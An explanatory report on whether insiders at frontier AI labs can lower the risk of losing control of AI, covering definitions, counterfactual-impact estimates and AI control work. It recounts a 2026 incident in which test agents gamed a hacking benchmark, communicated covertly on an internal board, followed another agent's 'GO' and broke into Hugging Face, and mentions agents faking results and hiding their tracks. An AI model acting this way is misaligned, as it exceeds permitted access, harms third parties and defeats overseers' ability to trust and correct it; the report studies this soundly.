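# Whether insiders at AI labs can reduce the risk of losing control of AI

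## Who the insiders are and what losing control of AI means

A few companies build the world's most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. These companies are called frontier labs because they train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Many people who work at them think a future system could escape human control and do enormous harm, and some took their jobs hoping to prevent that. An insider is anyone with a formal role at a frontier lab who can affect its decisions, whether as a director, trustee, executive, safety lead, researcher or other employee. How much insiders can lower the risk depends on which company decisions affect it and who influences those decisions.

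### What counts as loss of control

Losing control of AI means that AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. The loss of control is catastrophic when the harm is vast or permanent.

Experts disagree on what counts as losing control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that the systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ even on whether people can regain control. They therefore graded events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" does some damage and is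 fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

Loss of control differs from misuse and from ordinary product faults. In misuse, a person uses the system to cause harm, for example to design a biological weapon. In an ordinary product fault, the system fails at its task, for example by inventing a fact or writing code that does not run, whereas in loss of control it succeeds at something its makers never wanted. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the *International AI Safety Report*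 classes both product faults and loss of control as malfunctions. The distinction is less clear for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, because an agent's mistake can do damage before anybody has time to step in.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. Another, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for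 persistence and teamwork and never meant to release.

The trouble began in May, when an agent that lacked a file during a training run left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and wrote their own, and before the end of the month agents were trading information on the server and had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out. The security team repaired it, which also cleared the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

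By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new board. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in five days (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents that set out to cheat were mostly those with impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

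Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without doing the exercise. But they had read the published paper on the test, and they acted on the assumption that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, because it looked like a place to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained the flag, so the break-in was unnecessary.

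Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system and said that nobody yet knew which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about odd activity on its own network. On 20 July its staff connected that activity to the break-in, and on 21 July, a week after the attack, it told the public.

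The harm was limited, given how much access the agents gained. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests, according to the Hugging Face timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

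OpenAI's explanation changed as it learned more. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on the test and had looked for the solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, since they already had the answers. By late August, OpenAI had named four patterns in the models' behaviour. The first was reward hacking, in which a model trained to earn a score learns to get it in a way its trainers never intended. The others were persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, paused, and then carried on after another agent posted "GO", though a few others refused and left.

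OpenAI also admitted that it had a system for monitoring what models write while they reason, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Nobody misused these models. According to KQED, they were told to hack, but nobody told them to leave the test. The incident wasn't an ordinary malfunction either, because the models were alarmingly good at what they did. It probably counts as a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, because the damage was small by national standards and OpenAI could shut the models down once it knew. It falls well short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control. OpenAI still called it a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised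 me*, that it might be the last one the world gets.

Similar incidents were reported around the time of the attack. Anthropic announced at about the same time that its own models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two months before the attack, METR had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

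In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and blamed a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control and had made 27 of them public (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested those claims, and "loss of control" in the complaint covers far smaller events than the catastrophe that worries most researchers.

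### Who decides what inside a lab

Four kinds of decision bear on the risk, and the July incident involved nearly all of them.

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run and what the run will reward. Research leaders and the chief executive allocate computing power, and researchers design the tasks. The behaviours that caused the trouble in July grew at this stage. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a run that contributed to the research model.

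Internal use means that a company uses a model for its own tests and research, either before any customer sees it or with no plan to sell it. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, so a safety review just before release would never have covered it.

Releasing a model is the decision that outsiders see. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board-level Safety and Security Committee help oversee risk, and the company tests each model before release to decide which safeguards customers' versions need.

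Finally, labs decide how much to spend on safety, meaning how many people and how much computing power to put into making models behave well and monitoring them. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to security and safety work, and paid for much more monitoring. It could have paid for that monitoring in June.

Insiders at AI labs have different kinds of power. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and at Anthropic a separate body of trustees helps choose the directors. The chief executive sets priorities and budgets. Safety leads run the teams that study whether models do what their makers intend, a field known as alignment, and advise on whether a model is fit to use. Researchers build the models and are often the first to notice something odd. Security staff guard the systems and respond to alarms. Policy staff draft the company's rules and deal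 with governments.

One person can have the right to make a decision (formal authority) while another actually controls it (real authority). On 27 June the responders knew about the message board. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not grasp what it meant a week later, so whatever power they had to halt the tests was of little use. It is harder to establish how the staff arrived at their advice, because OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and excluded its own handling of the incident.

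### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as skill at cyberattacks, and tests each new model for it. It commits to strengthening its safeguards or holding the model back if the model has that ability.

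In practice, insiders do most of the risk assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Its main authors worked for Anthropic, two other researchers reviewed it internally, and METR reviewed it externally. Anthropic published the report as practice for duties that its policy might later impose.

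Companies can change the frameworks they write for themselves. Anthropic dropped a core safety commitment in early 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Legal requirements have begun to make up for some of this weakness. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control.

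### The ways an insider can act

Insiders have five main channels of influence:

- Technical work: they can build the tests, monitoring and training methods that make a model safer or expose a danger in it.
- Formal authority: they can use a legal or written right to decide, such as a director's vote or a safety lead's power to halt a run.
- Voice: they can object from within, alone or together with colleagues.
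- Disclosure: they can tell regulators, journalists or the public what the company has not told them.
- Exit: they can leave, silently or with a public statement.

### How large the risk is

Insiders' estimates of the danger reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just publicly resigned from the company. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to find one. According to MyJoyOnline, he also judged the risk from existing models to be low. This is consistent with his estimate because he is worried about systems that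 can improve themselves, which would result from decisions labs have not yet made.

Estimates like Hubinger's are old and widespread, which counts against some readers' view that his post was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, puts the chance of extinction far lower, at below 0.01%, according to the JLW Newsletter (2026). LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that today's language models are not intelligent in any meaningful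 sense, and that engineers will build fixed safeguards into future systems.

These figures are judgements, not measurements. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause. A disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from all causes, so the wording of the question must have affected the answers.

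More careful assessments give no number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February before the Hugging Face attack, found too little evidence to tell whether and how today's capabilities would grow into a risk of losing control. According to Computer Weekly, it also judged that AI systems could not yet cause such a loss. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. In September, as he was joining OpenAI's board, he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

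Much of the disagreement is about whether present safety methods will keep working as models grow stronger. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that more capable models usually follow their users' intentions better, and hope these models will help make their successors safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, replies that researchers can only nudge models towards better behaviour and have no reliable way to align them. Nolan adds that when a stronger model does misbehave, the consequences can be worse. Even if Hubinger's figure is ten times too high, there is still about a 1% chance that everybody dies, which is far more than any airline would accept. Readers who agree with LeCun, however, have little reason to care what insiders do about this danger.

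## How to estimate what one insider changes

Even if the risk is large, one person may be able to do very little about it. An insider's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with that person in place and what would have happened without them. Nobody observes what would have happened without them, so people tend to judge insiders by what they can see, which is often misleading.

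A researcher may spend a year building a test that her company would have built anyway, in which case her work doesn't change the risk. Seniority is also a poor guide to how much an insider changes. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, but the team reportedly never got access to that computing power. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. A well-meaning person can also make things worse by taking a safety job that the runner-up would have done better.

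### Who would have had the job instead

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing in the same post. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) gives the example of Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if she turns this one down, someone slightly less able takes it and saves nine. Sophie's counterfactual effect is therefore one life a week. MacAskill concluded that many graduates would do more good by taking a lucrative job and giving away much of the salary, because whoever else got that job would probably have kept the money.

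80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, spread this argument, sometimes too simply. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having suggested at times that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero. Replaceability means only that the true effect is smaller than it looks, and half of a large benefit is still large. Sometimes nobody else suitable will take the job at that salary, and sometimes the employer's first choice is much better than its second. The candidate who loses out also goes to work somewhere else. Todd (2012) had already explained in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that each appointment sets off a chain of replacements, and that a full account has to consider every link. For example, if the runner-up for a safety post at Anthropic joins METR instead, the person METR would otherwise have hired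 goes elsewhere too.

Sophie's replacement wants the same thing she does, but an insider's replacement at an AI lab may not, and this is the main objection to applying her case there. MacAskill discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone far more zealous. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would betray his deepest commitments. But if only results matter, George would do some good just by taking the job and working more slowly than the other candidate. MacAskill also gives the real example of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews from the Nazis.

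*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes some safety researchers who feel trapped. They believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but that if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm.

The strength of the objection depends on the post. Most people who apply to an alignment team are presumably worried about AI already, so the next candidate probably has similar values and skills. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* treats this as the usual situation. But the next candidate for a board seat, or for the job of deciding what a training run rewards, could easily be someone who cares mainly about growth. In that case the insider matters a great deal, even though the company would have had no trouble filling the post.

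Replaceability should be applied to the harm an insider does as well as the good. A researcher who says that somebody else would have made the model more capable anyway can't claim full credit for her safety work at the same company, unless she has reason to think her replacement would have neglected safety. 80,000 Hours doubts that someone else would have done as much harm anyway. A job offer is evidence that the person will do the work better than the next candidate, and so will do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, so an extra person means extra work gets done. The AI commentator Zvi objects on moral grounds in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing that it isn't fine to do an evil thing just because someone else would do it.

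### A simple formula

A rough estimate needs five quantities:

- r is the chance that this company causes a catastrophe.
- c is the chance that another company causes one, independently of this one.
- f is the fraction by which some safety measure cuts r.
- p is the chance that the company's adoption of the measure depends on this insider.
- h is the risk that the insider adds to the world, for example by speeding up capability work or by lending the company trust it doesn't deserve.

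The world escapes catastrophe only if neither this company nor any other causes one, and the chance of that is (1 − r) × (1 − c). The measure lowers r to r × (1 − f), which raises the chance of escape by f × r × (1 − c). The factor (1 − c) is there because one company's care saves nobody if another company causes the catastrophe anyway. Multiplying by p and subtracting h gives the insider's effect:

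fall in world risk = p × f × r × (1 − c) − h

The value of p depends on how replaceable the insider is. If the company has a 60% chance of adopting the measure with this insider and a 55% chance with the most likely replacement, p is 5%. So p is close to zero for a measure that the company would adopt anyway, and for one so expensive that nobody could persuade the company to adopt it.

For a hypothetical company, let r be 10% and c be 30%. The world's total risk is then 37%, and making the company perfectly safe would lower it by 7 percentage points. Before accounting for h, a researcher with a p of 5% who works on a measure with an f of 20% lowers world risk by 0.07 points. A director with a p of 30% who works on a measure with an f of 50% lowers it by 1.05 points, fifteen times as much.

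Now suppose each of them also adds 0.1 points of risk. The director's effect barely changes, falling to 0.95 points. The researcher's becomes −0.03, so the world would be slightly safer without her. She would break even if her p were about 7% instead of 5%. Nobody can measure influence that finely, so for many researchers even the direction of their effect is unknown.

An older calculation, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, gives smaller figures. It assumes that a safety workforce of 100,000 people would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, with each newcomer adding less than the last. One more career then averts 0.0049 points, about a fourteenth of the illustrative researcher's figure before h is applied. A second version assumes that a tenth of the people do 90% of the good. The median professional then averts about 0.003 points, while the average is 0.029, higher than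 the figure at the 90th percentile. If influence inside labs is nearly that uneven, we can learn almost nothing about a particular insider from an average.

The value of f is mostly guesswork too, although Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated how much the risk depends on a company's effort. The formula also holds c fixed, but c may rise if one company slows down and its rivals don't, or fall if rivals copy a good safety measure. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies over the following year. With the numbers above, lowering c by one point lowers the world's risk by 0.9 points, so an insider's idea, if it spreads, might do more good at other companies than at the insider's own.

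### What an insider adds to the risk

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who left a large grantmaker in late 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains why h deserves attention even when the insider means well. He argues that, to a first approximation, a worker strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who joins a company that makes the world more dangerous should therefore expect to add to the danger. By the same reasoning, h becomes a benefit at a company that makes the world safer.

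Carlsmith accepts that one person's work can have a good effect even when the institution's overall effect is not good. He thinks this is true of some people he knows at institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He has a similar view of some of Anthropic's safety researchers, including Evan Hubinger. But he wants such claims judged case by case, with an allowance for bias, and he treats whether the work is morally permissible as a separate question. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

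80,000 Hours judges that the great majority of jobs at a frontier lab, including those in marketing and recruitment, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI. Safety roles also do this, though less. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make models do what people want, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field.

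An insider's effect on outsiders' trust in the company is harder to estimate. Carlsmith worries that when people like him join a company, outsiders will take it as a stronger endorsement than they intend. He tried to limit this by publishing his reservations, including his view that AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future.

An h of 0.1 points may be far too high for an ordinary employee. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds a six-thousandth to the field. An equal share of the 37% risk in the example would be about 0.006 points, and the researcher would then do more good than harm. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical work. A leading researcher also surely counts for more than an equal share.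 But the example's estimate of the researcher's benefits is also high for one employee, since it assumes she removes, on average, 1% of everything dangerous about her company.

### Three hard cases

The table applies the formula to the two insiders above and to three whose situations are more complicated. All the figures are illustrative, c is 30% throughout, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

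| Insider | p | f | r | Fall in world risk before h | With h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Director | 30% | 50% | 10% | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Only safety person in a careless lab | 3% | 30% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Hundredth safety person in a careful lab | 1% | 10% | 5% | 0.004 | −0.10 |
| Person who matters only in one crisis | 2% | 80% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.46 |

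The only safety person in a careless lab has no allies, so p is low. But nobody else would ask for the measure, so the full effect of every argument they win is due to them. Their f may be high because nobody has yet done the easy things. The danger is in h, because a careless company can point to its one respected safety researcher whenever a regulator or a journalist asks questions, and even a little undeserved trust would wipe out the gain.

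The hundredth safety person in a careful lab has the opposite problem, because the other ninety-nine would probably have asked for the same measure. A comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* explains why dividing a field's total effect by its headcount overstates what one more person adds: 500 researchers probably have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000. The illustrative researcher's estimate has a similar problem. If a hundred people like her each removed 0.07 points of risk, together they would remove 7 points, which is all the risk her company adds to the world, so they can't all be right about their p. The hundredth person can still matter by doing something the others have neglected, and at a company that makes the world safer, h may not be a downside. Even so, Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already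 employs too much of the field's talent, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem.

Some insiders have no effect for years and then a very large effect for a week. For example, someone with enough standing to insist on halting OpenAI's test run after the alert of 27 June might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but nothing in their earlier record would have shown that they could.

For the person in the last row, suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis in which the company has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the insider has a 20% chance of being present, knowing what is going on and winning the argument, and that winning removes 80% of the danger. The chance of both the crisis and the insider's success, p, is then 2%, and the gain is 0.56 points. Using the company's overall r of 10% would give only 0.11 points, which is too low because this insider's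 influence is concentrated in the situation where the danger is greatest. But if the insider adds 0.1 points of risk every year while waiting, that cancels the expected gain in under six years. An insider who has used up their influence on smaller disputes may also have none left when the crisis comes.

### What counts as evidence of influence

The quantity p matters most of the five for judging an individual, but hardly anyone can observe it, because a company makes each decision only once. For example, nobody can rerun 27 June with a more stubborn person on call to see whether the outcome changes.

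Shared influence makes p even harder to estimate. If five people object to a release and any one of them could have stopped it alone, each has a p of zero, even though the release would have gone ahead if all five had been absent. If stopping it took all five, each has a p of 100%. Individual values of p therefore don't add up to the group's effect. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* similarly criticizes career advice for judging each person's choice separately, which misses what a whole community could do by withdrawing together. The difference between one person's effect and a group's can also favour leaving. Zvi grants that labs would be less likely to make AI safe if every safety-minded employee left, but he doesn't think it's obvious that one more departure does any harm.

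Influence also leaves little evidence. A manager may drop a plan because she knows the safety team would oppose it, leaving no record of the team's influence. Accounts from the people involved may also be biased, because insiders like to think their years at the company were worthwhile and companies like to credit their own good judgement.

Timing is the easiest evidence to get. If the company changed its plan soon after an insider objected, and before a regulator, a journalist or a rival gave it another reason to, that is some evidence that the insider influenced the change. *What should you do next?*, an 80,000 Hours page of career advice for lab staff, credits OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities with "prompting meaningful clarifications and commitments". This may well be right, but estimating p from it would require knowing when the employees spoke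 up, who else was complaining at the time, and whether OpenAI had already planned to make the commitments.

Documents can settle some questions about what an insider changed. A draft from before the insider objected shows what the company intended to do, and minutes or emails may show which argument changed people's minds. These documents are much better evidence than memory, but they seldom become public without a lawsuit or a leak.

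80,000 Hours advises people to judge a lab by big expenditures and other costly commitments, and to give less weight to its statements. An expensive measure suggests that someone inside had to persuade the company to adopt it, while one that costs nothing may have been adopted anyway or for show. Carlsmith is wary of any plan for doing good that relies on Anthropic sacrificing significant commercial success. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees the same obstacle in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He concedes that insiders have far better information and resources than the public, but argues that safety work doesn't slow the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model.

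In 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Few companies would give up weeks of training for appearances, so the pause is good evidence that someone took the danger seriously. It's weak evidence that any particular insider made a difference, because the safety staff, the security team, the lawyers and the chief executive all had reasons to want a pause after the events of July. Safety testers later told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Whoever persuaded the company to pause either failed to prevent the release or didn't argue against it.

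In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin calls the record of staff objections and outside pressure "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort behind it, and attributes it partly to companies' fear of losing the talent they need. If that fear is the reason, companies should give way most often to the people who are hardest to replace, and outsiders can check whether they do. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes good AI researchers as "nearly irreplaceable" and worth tens of millions of dollars each. Many of them build capabilities and have never worked on safety. A capabilities researcher who threatens to leave over a dangerous model may therefore have a higher p than the safety researcher who first noticed the danger.

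## What a small safety team can do with little support from its company

A safety researcher who is easy to replace has little bargaining power, but some safety work needs hardly anyone's agreement. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) argued that ten thoughtful people doing such work could make even a careless company substantially less dangerous. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, the AI safety group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

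### Ten people in a careless company

Shlegeris distinguishes four levels of caution that a company might show towards misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended:

- In the "safety case" regime, the company wants good grounds to believe that its AIs will stay under control. Shlegeris takes this to mean less than a 1% chance that they escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubts that competition will let companies be so careful.
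- A rushed but reasonable company takes the danger seriously but has too little time to deal with it properly.
- A rushed and unreasonable company is bad at putting safeguards in place and unwilling to make much effort.
- In an existential war, the people in charge would as soon lose to their own AIs as to the enemy, so they accept enormous risks.

The ten people work at a rushed and unreasonable company that claims to care about the dangers of AI but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Shlegeris finds this "scarily plausible". If one company is well ahead, it could easily be a careless one, and if several companies have equally powerful AI, some will almost certainly be careless. He also thinks that if powerful AI arrives soon, safety work may get no more support than this.

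The argument depends on how the company works. Like many start-ups, it lets people act on their own initiative, so the ten are fairly free to do what they want. But they have very little political capital, the goodwill they would need to ask for unpopular things. They can continue only as long as it is easier to tolerate them than to fire them.

A small safety team has little computing power, so any safety measure it introduces can't use much of it. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's total. The measure also can't make colleagues' work harder, or they will get rid of it. The team can still do something very complicated if it handles all the complexity itself.

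Within those limits, the ten can do the same kinds of work as a responsible company. They can gather concrete evidence of risk, which might persuade the company to take misalignment more seriously. They can put in place safety measures that make an AI less likely to escape or do other serious damage. And they can do alignment research to try to produce a model that people could trust, as far as possible, to take over decisions from them.

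Shlegeris is most interested in the safety measures, particularly AI control, which Redwood studies. Researchers design control techniques to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. For example, a team might read records of what AI agents have done inside the company and follow up anything suspicious, without changing how people use the agents. His argument favours the kind of research his own group does, which is a reason to examine the objections carefully.

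### What colleagues will put up with

Rohin Shah, who has worked on safety at Google, objected in the comments on the essay that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without changing anyone else's work. Large companies' software is complicated and has to satisfy many constraints. Even asking a colleague for information takes their time. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers barely get a system working before they move on to the next one, so anyone who wants to change the earlier system must offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it.

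Somebody replied that Shah was thinking too much of Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would deal mainly with AI used inside the company. Shah made an exception for monitoring internal AI use after the fact, which would burden some people but probably not many, and which the team could combine with analyses that the company wanted anyway. Somebody else suggested measures that improve the product, such as catching users' attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The two sides still disagreed about how many measures colleagues would tolerate, but both thought that monitoring was probably one of them.

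Shlegeris and Shah also disagreed about whether the team would get 3% of the company's computing power. Ten people among perhaps 1,000 researchers are 1% of the research staff. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate argued that the team could get more than its share, because much of what it would ask for is obviously reasonable and serves several purposes. Shah thought it would get less, because safety teams need less computing power than teams building new capabilities and the company presumably values their work less. He guessed 0.3%, but added that a team could still do useful safety work with that much.

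Shah also saw no reason to assume that the ten would be especially well chosen. Another objection was that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little. The reply conceded that some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are rare but not unknown among safety researchers. This narrows the argument considerably, because a company can easily have ten worried employees, none of whom knows how to secure a budget.

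The team could fail because it lacks information, even if its measures placed no burden on the company. A company may keep its projects so separate that the safety team can't inspect risky work itself and has to ask each group to do its own checking. Shah replied that this can happen without anyone intending it, since information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless somebody works to improve it. The ten are hardly better off if the problem is accidental. Leaders may also fail to understand a warning even when it reaches them, as happened at OpenAI after the alert of 27 June.

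The commenter who raised the problem of separated projects also worried that a company might start to see people who care about misalignment as troublemakers and stop hiring them. Another worry was that the company's AI might become so good at research that a small, trusted group could build the most powerful system in secret, either to prevent leaks or to seize power. A secret project is probably the hardest of these problems for Shlegeris to answer, because ten people can't influence a project they don't know about.

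A careless company may stop its staff from gathering evidence of risk, or forbid them to publish findings that embarrass it. But the same company may dismiss research done elsewhere, and the commenter who pointed this out couldn't decide which problem mattered more. According to another comment, if safeguards and alignment research both prove too ambitious, the team could give up on making things go well and try only to prevent the worst outcomes.

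### Research that outsiders hand over

Many more people who worry about an AI catastrophe will work outside the careless company than inside it. Shlegeris therefore wants outsiders to do as much of the work as they can, in a form the ten can bring in and use. He calls this exportable research. Researchers at a university or another AI company might, for example, design a way of monitoring AI agents, find its weaknesses and work out how to run it cheaply. The ten would then only have to adapt it to their company's systems.

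In the formula for an insider's effect, outsiders can increase the fraction of the danger that a measure removes. But someone still has to get the company to adopt the measure, and only insiders are well placed to do that. One commenter remarked that safety techniques count only if companies deploy them in time.

How much a company should focus on research that other companies can use depends on who is ahead. If a single careless company leads, Shlegeris suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can use over reducing the risks from their own AI. If several companies are level, he thinks a small safety team should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at its own company. It can leave research that benefits everyone to the more careful companies, which can use equally powerful AI to do it.

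Outside assessors could also do some of a small team's evidence gathering. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an arrangement for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. The team would still have to build the safeguards, and a company as careless as the one Shlegeris imagines might not let the assessors in.

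### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, whose conversations with Shlegeris helped shape the essay, has tried to estimate how much the risk depends on political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do about it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, from the most will to the least:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which buys about ten years for safety work while AI develops slowly and under control.
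- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
- In Plan C, the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment. It hurries to reach the point where it can hand the work over to AI systems, even if the result is somewhat improvised.
- In Plan D, the company as a whole does very little, but a small team inside it has some computing power. The team tries to get useful research out of the AIs and to prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
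- In Plan E, almost nobody is working on the problem, so the priority is to create more political will.

Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. He concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D.

The step from Plan E to Plan D matters most for Shlegeris's argument, because Plan D has roughly the team he describes and Plan E has almost nobody. The size of that step is Greenblatt's judgement of how much such a team helps, and there has been no AI takeover to check it against. The gap probably also reflects differences between the companies themselves, since a company that tolerates ten safety researchers is likely to be a little more careful in other ways than a company that has none.

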